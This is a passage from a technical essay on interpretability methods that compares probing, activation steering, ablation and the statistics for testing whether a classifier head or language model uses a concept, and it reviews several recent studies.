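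The positive control moves features a distance L along w_a − w_b, which must raise the margin by L times the length of that vector. If this edit changes few answers, unchanged answers after the concept edit are not evidence that the head ignores the concept. Mixing w_a − w_b with a readout-null direction gives a direction with any chosen cosine to w_a − w_b, such as 0.05 or 0.1. Edits along these mixed directions show how small an effect the test can detect. Luo and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration before reporting a negative result. Quirke likewise counts a zero result only if checks fixed beforehand succeed, and drew no conclusion from a Llama experiment that failed them.

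### Features the encoder never produces

In a linear head, doubling an edit doubles the change in margin, so a very large edit causes no new kind of behavior. However, the measured response may be to features that no real image would produce. With a hidden layer, a large edit can also make the head behave in ways it doesn't under small edits.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four features. Class A contains the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network classifies the result as A, but only through a hidden unit that is zero for all four natural vectors. The edit therefore changes the classification without showing how the network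 normally recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues also examined three common editing methods in language models, including adding a difference of means. All three produced features that were further from real features than two sets of real features were from each other. This may not matter if the difference lies in a direction that doesn't affect the readout, depending on the claim the edit is meant to support.

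Distance from real features is a useful check, but over thousands of dimensions it can miss a highly unusual edit. Suppose the features of pictures in one class have a total variance of 100, so two pictures are typically about 14.1 apart. If the gap is 1, moving one picture by three gaps along the concept direction raises that distance to only about 14.5. But if the standard deviation along that direction is 0.22, the same edit moves the picture about 14 standard deviations. The investigator should first compare the edited picture's position along the concept direction with the range for real pictures of the same class.

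An edit can also create an unnatural combination of features while keeping each one within its range. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a head has weights (1, −1, ½, ½), and the first two features are always equal, so their effects cancel. Changing (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 1, 1) breaks that equality and flips the margin from 1 to −1, even though the second feature is 3 for some other inputs. The investigator can check for such cases by fitting a flat surface to the nearest real feature vectors and measuring how far the edited vector lies from it.

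Trying several strengths, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 gaps, shows where an effect begins. Effects within the natural range matter most, because a concept is used only if its variation in real pictures changes the output. A restoration test has two such ranges, one for the repaired encoder and one for the encoder before the repair. An effect that appears only in the older, wider range shows what the classifier would do if the encoder returned to its old features, not what it does now.

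### Zeroing registers in DINO

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how badly an unrealistic edit can mislead. Registers are extra tokens that some image transformers process alongside the image patches but that correspond to no part of the picture. They overwrote the four registers of two small DINO models throughout the network, then measured a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet pictures and a segmentation score, both in percent.

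| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average register values | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other pictures | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

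Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's accuracy by 36.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of 34.8 to 38.3. The interval covers only sampling error, not error caused by a bad edit. None of the realistic replacements changed any score in the table by more than half a point, so on these tasks the models need plausible values in the registers, but not the values from the particular image.

Two further checks support this conclusion. Zeroing four random patches instead lowered accuracy by at most about one point, so zeroing any four tokens isn't enough to make the models fail. Replacing the token that summarises the whole picture with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent, which is chance, so this kind of replacement does reveal when a model depends on a token. Zeroing also changed the patch features much more than the realistic replacements did. The cosine between the old and new features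 fell to about 0.6 with zeroing, but stayed at or above 0.95 with the realistic replacements. The larger versions of both models showed the same pattern.

### The subspace illusion

An edit can also mislead if its direction mixes a part that tracks the concept with a different part that changes the head's output. In the earlier example, a concept that changed only the third feature had no effect on a head with margin weights (2, 1, 0), but an edit along the wrongly estimated direction (0, 1, 1) raised the margin by 1.

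This direction splits into a visible part, (0.4, 0.2, 0), and a readout-null part, (−0.4, 0.8, 1). Pictures with and without the concept have the same average position along the visible part, so an edit that uses only this part adds nothing. The two groups differ along the null part, but moving along it doesn't change the margin. The margin changes only when the edit measures the concept along the null part and moves the features along the visible part.

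Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found a case in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for instance, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that would push the model towards the wrong name when they copied the position along it from a sentence with the names in the other order.

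They did this both inside a single MLP layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage reduction in the score difference between the names and the share of answers that became wrong. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

| What they copied | Single block: reduction | Single block: wrong answers | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: wrong answers |
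|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its visible part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| All features | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the single block, removing the null part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the visible part kept most of the effect, though the split is only approximate because "visible" there means visible to three later attention heads. The search also found a direction with a stronger effect in the block after its weights were replaced with random numbers. A search for directions that change the output can apparently succeed almost anywhere. A difference of means is safer because it isn't selected for its effect on the head.

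*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and regards such cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of features. Its main argument uses Makelov, Lange and Nanda's own toy network, which turns a number x into the features (x, 0, x) and applies the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x and comes entirely from the third feature. Replacing the component along (1, 1, 0) at x = 1 with its value at x = 5 gives the features (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output as copying the third feature.

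Wu and colleagues show that the third feature also fails the split test. Its visible part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the wrong direction scores higher. Both figures use the visible parts at their reduced lengths. When these parts are rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, both directions give 5 and the test can't distinguish them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda themselves point out that rotating the toy network's features would swap the roles of the two directions.

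The reply also objects that an edit which changes 4.2 percent of answers has found almost nothing. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an edit lowers this to 0.5025, the score difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda counter that several components often share a task, so one that reliably moves the score halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Their second experiment, on factual knowledge, is more open to criticism because they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on that pair.

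For a two-class linear head, the investigator can avoid much of this dispute by comparing the edit's effect on the margin with the concept's natural average effect. In the three-feature example, the edit moves the margin by 1 and the natural effect is 0, so the edit created its own effect. In the toy network, both directions reproduce the natural effect, so they describe the same real dependence.

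### Statistics

The GPT-2 results show why it helps to report both margins, which reveal small effects, and changed answers, which show whether those effects matter for behaviour. Both should be reported separately for each combination of class and concept. Answers that became wrong should also be counted separately from those that became right, because the two can cancel out.

Each picture is measured before and after the edit, so the analysis should use the change in the head's output for each picture. To get a confidence interval, the investigator can resample the pictures within each group many times and repeat the calculation. If the claim is about the concept rather than one estimate of its direction, the investigator should also re-estimate the direction each time. For CelebA, the resampling should be by person, because photographs of the same celebrity aren't independent.

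Exact binomial intervals, which Quirke uses for several of his tests, suit small counts of changed answers. If an edit changes 10 of the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 13 percent. If it changes none, the interval runs from 0 to 2.7 percent.

Testing on more images makes a result about one head more precise, but a claim about a training method needs several networks trained with that method. Lu and Ji trained five per method, and the worst-group accuracy of A-NegGrad+ on Waterbirds averaged 38.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points across networks. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of roughly 33 to 45 percent. Five networks are also too few for some tests to reach p < 0.05. Even if an edit lowers accuracy in all five, a two-sided sign test, which considers only the direction of each change,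 gives p = 0.06.

The investigator should choose the strengths without looking at the outcome of interest. Luo and colleagues set theirs using only unrelated prompts. Otherwise it is easy to try many strengths and report the best one. The number of control directions also needs planning. If k of B controls do at least as well as the concept direction, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 controls, p can't fall below 0.0099. Luo and colleagues used three kinds of control and corrected for the multiple tests with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with the significance level divided by m, the next with the level divided by m − 1, and so on. At a level of 0.01, the smallest p-value therefore had to be no more than 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. This was impossible with 100 controls of each kind, so they used 320.

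Testing many concepts requires the same correction for multiple comparisons. If a head ignores all 39 CelebA attributes other than the class, about two will still pass at the 5 percent level by chance. Under Holm's method, the attribute with the smallest p-value must fall below 0.0013, and a test needs at least 779 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The correction can change conclusions. At one strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, both 95 percent intervals excluded zero, but both corrected p-values were 0.055.

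With enough images, almost any concept will have a statistically significant effect, because its direction will rarely be exactly perpendicular to the head's weights. The p-value therefore matters less than the smallest effect that the written plan counts as important. *Detection != Reliable Control* set this threshold at one point on a seven-point scale. A non-significant result isn't enough to show that a head makes no important use of a concept, because the whole confidence interval for the effect has to lie below the planned threshold.

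### From results to claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim about a model's internal features. A probe supports a claim of association, and an edit supports a claim about its average effect on the inputs tested. A claim about what would have happened to one particular input needs stronger evidence. A fixed head's output for an edited vector is easy to compute, but finding the vector the encoder would have produced against a different background requires a second version of the picture with that background.

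| Pattern of results | Claim it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats shuffled labels within each class | The concept is readable | Whether the head uses it |
| The margin differs with the concept in real pictures, removal shrinks the difference, and the controls do much less | This head uses the concept, or something that accompanies it, in these data | Whether other heads or other data would give the same result |
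| The same, with pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept | This head uses the concept itself | The same |
| The concept is readable, its effect is reliably below the threshold in every class, and the positive control works | This head makes no important use of the average concept direction | Use that differs from picture to picture, such as opposite responses to oceans and lakes |
| The edit beats random directions but not those of unrelated concepts | The head is sensitive to the direction | Whether the effect has anything to do with this concept |
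| The edit's effect is much larger than the natural difference and disappears when only the visible part remains | The edit created most of the effect | Whether the head uses the concept along another direction |
| An effect appears only beyond the range of real features | The head would respond to such features | Whether any picture can produce them |
| A repair reduced the concept's effect, and strengthening what remains brings back its typical errors while the controls don't | The concept is restorable at the stated strength | Whether this will happen in practice |
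| The readout-null edit moves a linear head's margin, or the head-weight edit doesn't | None, because the test is faulty | Everything |

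## When more layers lie between the features and the output

Most language-model studies edit the features at a middle layer, so the edited features pass through many more layers before they reach the head. A vector d added to the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, affects the head in two ways: the total carries d forward, and d changes what the later layers add. For a small edit, and leaving normalisation aside, the margin changes by about

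w · (d + Jd)

where w is the head's margin weights and Jd is the change that d causes in everything the later layers add. Unlike w, J varies from input to input.

With the same margin weights (2, 1, 0), adding (0, 1, 0) directly before the head raises the margin by 1. If the edit is made earlier and a later layer subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from that feature, the margin rises by only 0.2. If the layer subtracts 1.5 times the feature, the margin falls by 0.5. Adding (0, 0, 1) has no direct effect, but it raises the margin by 2 if a later layer copies the third feature into the first. The investigator can't work out these effects from the head's weights alone and has to run the rest of the model.

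### Later layers that push back

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reported on disabling single attention heads, which move information between words and are unrelated to a classifier head. The compensation in the final block of neurons was spread across many neurons. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change.

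Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to make the repair. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the difference in these neurons' activity between the two statements by λ, so 1 leaves the model alone, 0 removes the difference and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

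contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ, called a counterweight, opposes the neurons even in the unedited model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±0.5 well. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

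Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the margin and another component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron lowers the margin by only 1, because the subtraction disappears too. This correctly measures the effect of removal on the output but understates the neuron's own contribution of 3.

### Readable from step 1,000, but no steering effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked readability and steering (adding a vector to the features) during the training of Pythia, a family of language models. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight published checkpoints (copies saved during training), from step 1,000 to step 143,000. One of its four kinds of task is a plain contrast between answers. The other three add distracting cues, a strong prior for another answer, or interference from a related task.

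Xun trained a linear probe to read the target variable at one layer per test, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The probes scored at least 0.990 for every model and checkpoint on the development data, and at least 0.982 on the test data. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own outputs reflected the answer only much later in training. The largest model's output scored 0.524 at step 1,000 and 0.909 at the end. The experiments included no untrained network for comparison, so the probes' high early scores may come partly from the wording of the prompts.

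Xun then added the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, at the same layer. The outcome was the score of the answer token minus the highest score of any other token. If e is the average change in this outcome, the effect measure is

z = (e − mean effect of random edits) / (standard deviation of those effects)

where the random edits have the same length and location. A z between −2 and 2 counts as no detectable effect. The table gives z for every model and checkpoint, with the exceptions in bold.

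| Training step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | **2.49** |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
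| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 cells, the effect of the probe direction fell within the range for random directions. Four of the five exceptions are negative, meaning that pushing the features towards the answer made the answer less likely, and all four come from the first 2,000 steps. The single positive result disappeared by the next checkpoint. If the probe directions were no different from random ones, about two cells would fall outside the range by chance, and five or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. The early cluster of negative results is suggestive but not strong evidence.

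The effects were also small. None changed the answer score by more than 0.016, while the median random edit changed it by 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model.

Xun explains the result by comparing the edit's effect with "headroom", the typical size of the features' component along the probe direction. In the 12B model, headroom grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, and at the end the edit's effect was only 0.108 percent of headroom. Xun concludes that the model uses the direction less and less. The ratio doesn't support this conclusion, because the edit always has length 1, so the ratio would fall 57-fold even if the model's sensitivity to the direction never changed. In that case, the model's use of natural variation along the direction (sensitivity times headroom) would have grown 57-fold. At the final checkpoint, this product is about 0.0023 × 2.16 = 0.005, which is still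 negligible, so the null result still holds.

The fixed length is also a problem because an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 in the 12B model but less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that the effects stayed flat at other strengths but doesn't list them.

A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family, found the same pattern in a weaker form. Under Xun's plan, a replication with fewer than three sizes could count only as "weak", whatever its results. Steering doesn't fail throughout training in every model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) examined checkpoints of a model called Crystal and found that adding a direction for a concept such as anger began to work late in training.

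### Why one failed edit does not show that a concept is unused

Xun's edit followed the probe's weights, which are a filter and not a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three language models. They tested a range of directions given by

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means)

where Σ is the covariance within each concept group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the filter, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they chose strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

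Reading worked best with λ near the average variance per feature, and steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times as large. For truthfulness, steering along the best direction for reading had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two effects were about equal. A filter can therefore miss much of an effect, but a loss of this size wouldn't by itself reduce a large effect to Xun's near-zero one.

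Probes can steer a model better than a difference of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conflicting formatting instructions, such as JSON against plain text. A difference of means separated the cases best, but it steered the model poorly and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each conflict, steered it well.

An edit may also fail because it is made in the wrong place. The model may have already read the variable at an earlier layer, or may take it from another word in the prompt. Other parts of the model may cancel most of the edit's effect. The model may also use the variable differently in different contexts, so that no single vector has a consistent effect. Xun's null result shows only that these particular vectors, at these sites, changed the answer no more than random ones did.

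### Restored features and steered answers

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings that listed each shape's type and dimensions but not the constraints between shapes. The task was to choose the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint". On a score averaged over the eight classes, where guessing gives 0.125, linear probes reached 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8 percent of the time. Correcting for this kind of bias raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes.

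For three of the models, Liang and colleagues added noise to the input for one shape and kept the 127 to 147 examples per model in which this changed the probe's prediction. They then restored the shape's original features at one layer and ran the remaining layers. This brought back the probe's original prediction in 75 to 84 percent of cases when they restored the features at layer 4, and in 44 to 58 percent when they restored them at the layer the probe reads.

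Steering, which added the difference of means between "no constraint" and "parallel" to the features of both shapes, did much worse. At the highest strength, between 0 and 7.0 percent of 200 answers changed to "parallel", compared with 0.5 to 8.2 percent for random directions. In a second task, about whether a whole drawing had enough constraints, steering changed no answers to the target at any strength.

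Liang and colleagues scored restoration on the probe and steering on the model's own answer, so, as they note, the two experiments can be compared only qualitatively. The probe's input is the features of the two shapes side by side, so restoring one shape at the probe's layer repairs exactly half of that input. The probe's recovery therefore can't show that the model uses those features to answer.

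The steering vector still affected the output of the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding it at layer 4 changed 87.5 percent of the answers, compared with 32.1 percent for random directions, but the new answers were rarely "parallel". One possible reason is that whether two lines are parallel depends on how their angles compare, and adding the same vector to both lines may not change that comparison consistently.

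Fine-tuning three models on only 400 labelled pairs raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699. The models could therefore learn the task quickly, but fine-tuning changes both the features and the layers that read them, so these scores don't show what the original models were using.

### Medical mistakes that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a signal that could correct a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the long wrong ones "overthinking". A probe on the features at the end of an answer distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6 percent accuracy. The signal is weak, since always choosing the more common type would give 66.7 percent. With both types weighted equally, the probe scored 62.3 percent,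 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Liu tried 29 versions of steering, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along the direction shared by all types of mistake lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Projecting out the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average. As a positive control, the same code did steer the model's refusals.

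In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering did change 38 to 56 percent of the answers, but the changes didn't help. A direction that marks an answer as mistaken does not necessarily contain the information needed to correct it. Timing is another difficulty, because a probe could predict overthinking with only 54.4 percent accuracy before the model began to answer. Much of the signal seems to appear while the answer is being written.

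An edit computed by a small nonlinear network did slightly better. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Liu takes this as preliminary evidence that the failure is partly due to the use of fixed linear edits. The readable signal was also useful without steering. When the model withheld the 40 percent of answers that a correctness probe scored lowest, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

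*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medical triage. A model's features distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, but only one of four editing methods corrected more errors than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. In contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a direction for correctness could steer Qwen2-7B. Accuracy was 9.1 points higher with the strongest positive edit than with the strongest negative one, while the same difference for a random direction was −0.8 points. Some of the 9.1-point difference may come from the negative edit lowering accuracy, so the result shows control over the answers but not necessarily an improvement on the unedited model.

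### Steering towards answers that a decoder cannot read

A vector can also steer a model when the right answer can't be decoded from the features. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six language models. The steering vector was the average features of prompts with 15 worked examples minus those of prompts with none. To test whether the answer could be decoded, Nadaf applied the model's own last layer to the features at each earlier layer (the logit lens) and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

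With a threshold of 10 percent for both measures, steering worked but the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. The reverse happened in three. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at an early layer produced the right capital 88.0 percent of the time, while the lens found it no more than 5.6 percent of the time at any layer.

A weak decoder explains some of these cases. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in 5 of the 10. The probe also had to beat a copy trained on shuffled labels. This check was necessary because the copy did as well as the real probe on the colours of objects. No decoder succeeded in the other five cases, but each task had only 60 to 95 examples, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information was absent.

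The lens is used to look for the answer, such as "Paris", in an unedited prompt. The vector may instead encode an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out, and this would explain the result. Nadaf favours this explanation, since even vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy gave meaningless lists of words under the lens. The instruction could still be easy to read, because the vector is the difference between the averages of two groups of prompts.

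### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed concept directions as differences of means in the outputs of single attention heads. They did this for five concepts, including wealth-seeking and truthfulness, in three language models. Some of these directions detected the concept very well, yet adding them made the model express it less. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had a detection score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, but the model's wealth-seeking fell steadily as the direction's strength increased.

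For each model and concept, they selected the three strongest inverted and three strongest normal directions on validation data, then retested all 90 on new data. Because they selected only the strongest directions, the results show that inverted directions exist but not how common they are. The inverted directions usually also made the features of later attention heads look as if the concept were absent. The sign of that downstream response alone separated inverted from normal directions with 82 percent accuracy.

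Torop and colleagues used this response to choose signs for a standard method that steers many attention heads at once. Reversing the sign for heads with a negative response improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. A counterweight would behave like these heads, since it responds when the concept is present and pushes against it. They didn't test whether counterweights cause the negative responses.

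### What carries over to a single linear head

When the edited features go straight into a linear head, Jd is zero, so no later layer can compensate for the edit or process it further. A null result is therefore much more informative than in Xun's study. If moving features along a class's difference of means leaves the margin unchanged, with a narrow confidence interval, the concept has no important average effect on that head in that class.

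Nadaf's gap can't arise here either, because applying the head's weights to a vector gives that vector's exact effect on every score. A linear head can only show the simpler mismatch described earlier, where it is sensitive to a direction in which the concept never moves the features.

Adding the full difference of means cannot cause inversion, because it changes the margin by exactly the difference in average margin between real pictures with and without the concept. Adding only some of its components can. If a concept shifts the features by (1, 1) and the margin weights are (2, −1), the concept raises the margin by 1, but raising the second feature alone lowers it, even though that feature detects the concept. Adding a probe's weights can also cause inversion. In the earlier example with the pattern (1, 0) and the filter (2.78, −2.22), a head with weights (0.5, 1) gives pictures with the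 concept a margin 0.5 higher, yet adding the filter lowers the margin by 0.83.

The measurement problems that arise with language models also arise with linear heads. A linear head can seem to ignore a concept because the investigator used a filter or an edit much smaller than the natural gap. A probe's recovery after an edit is as weak evidence about a linear head as it is about a language model.

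The difficulties of later processing return when the head has a hidden layer or when edits are made at an earlier layer of an image classifier. Wang and Lu found this when they copied cue-free features into different layers.
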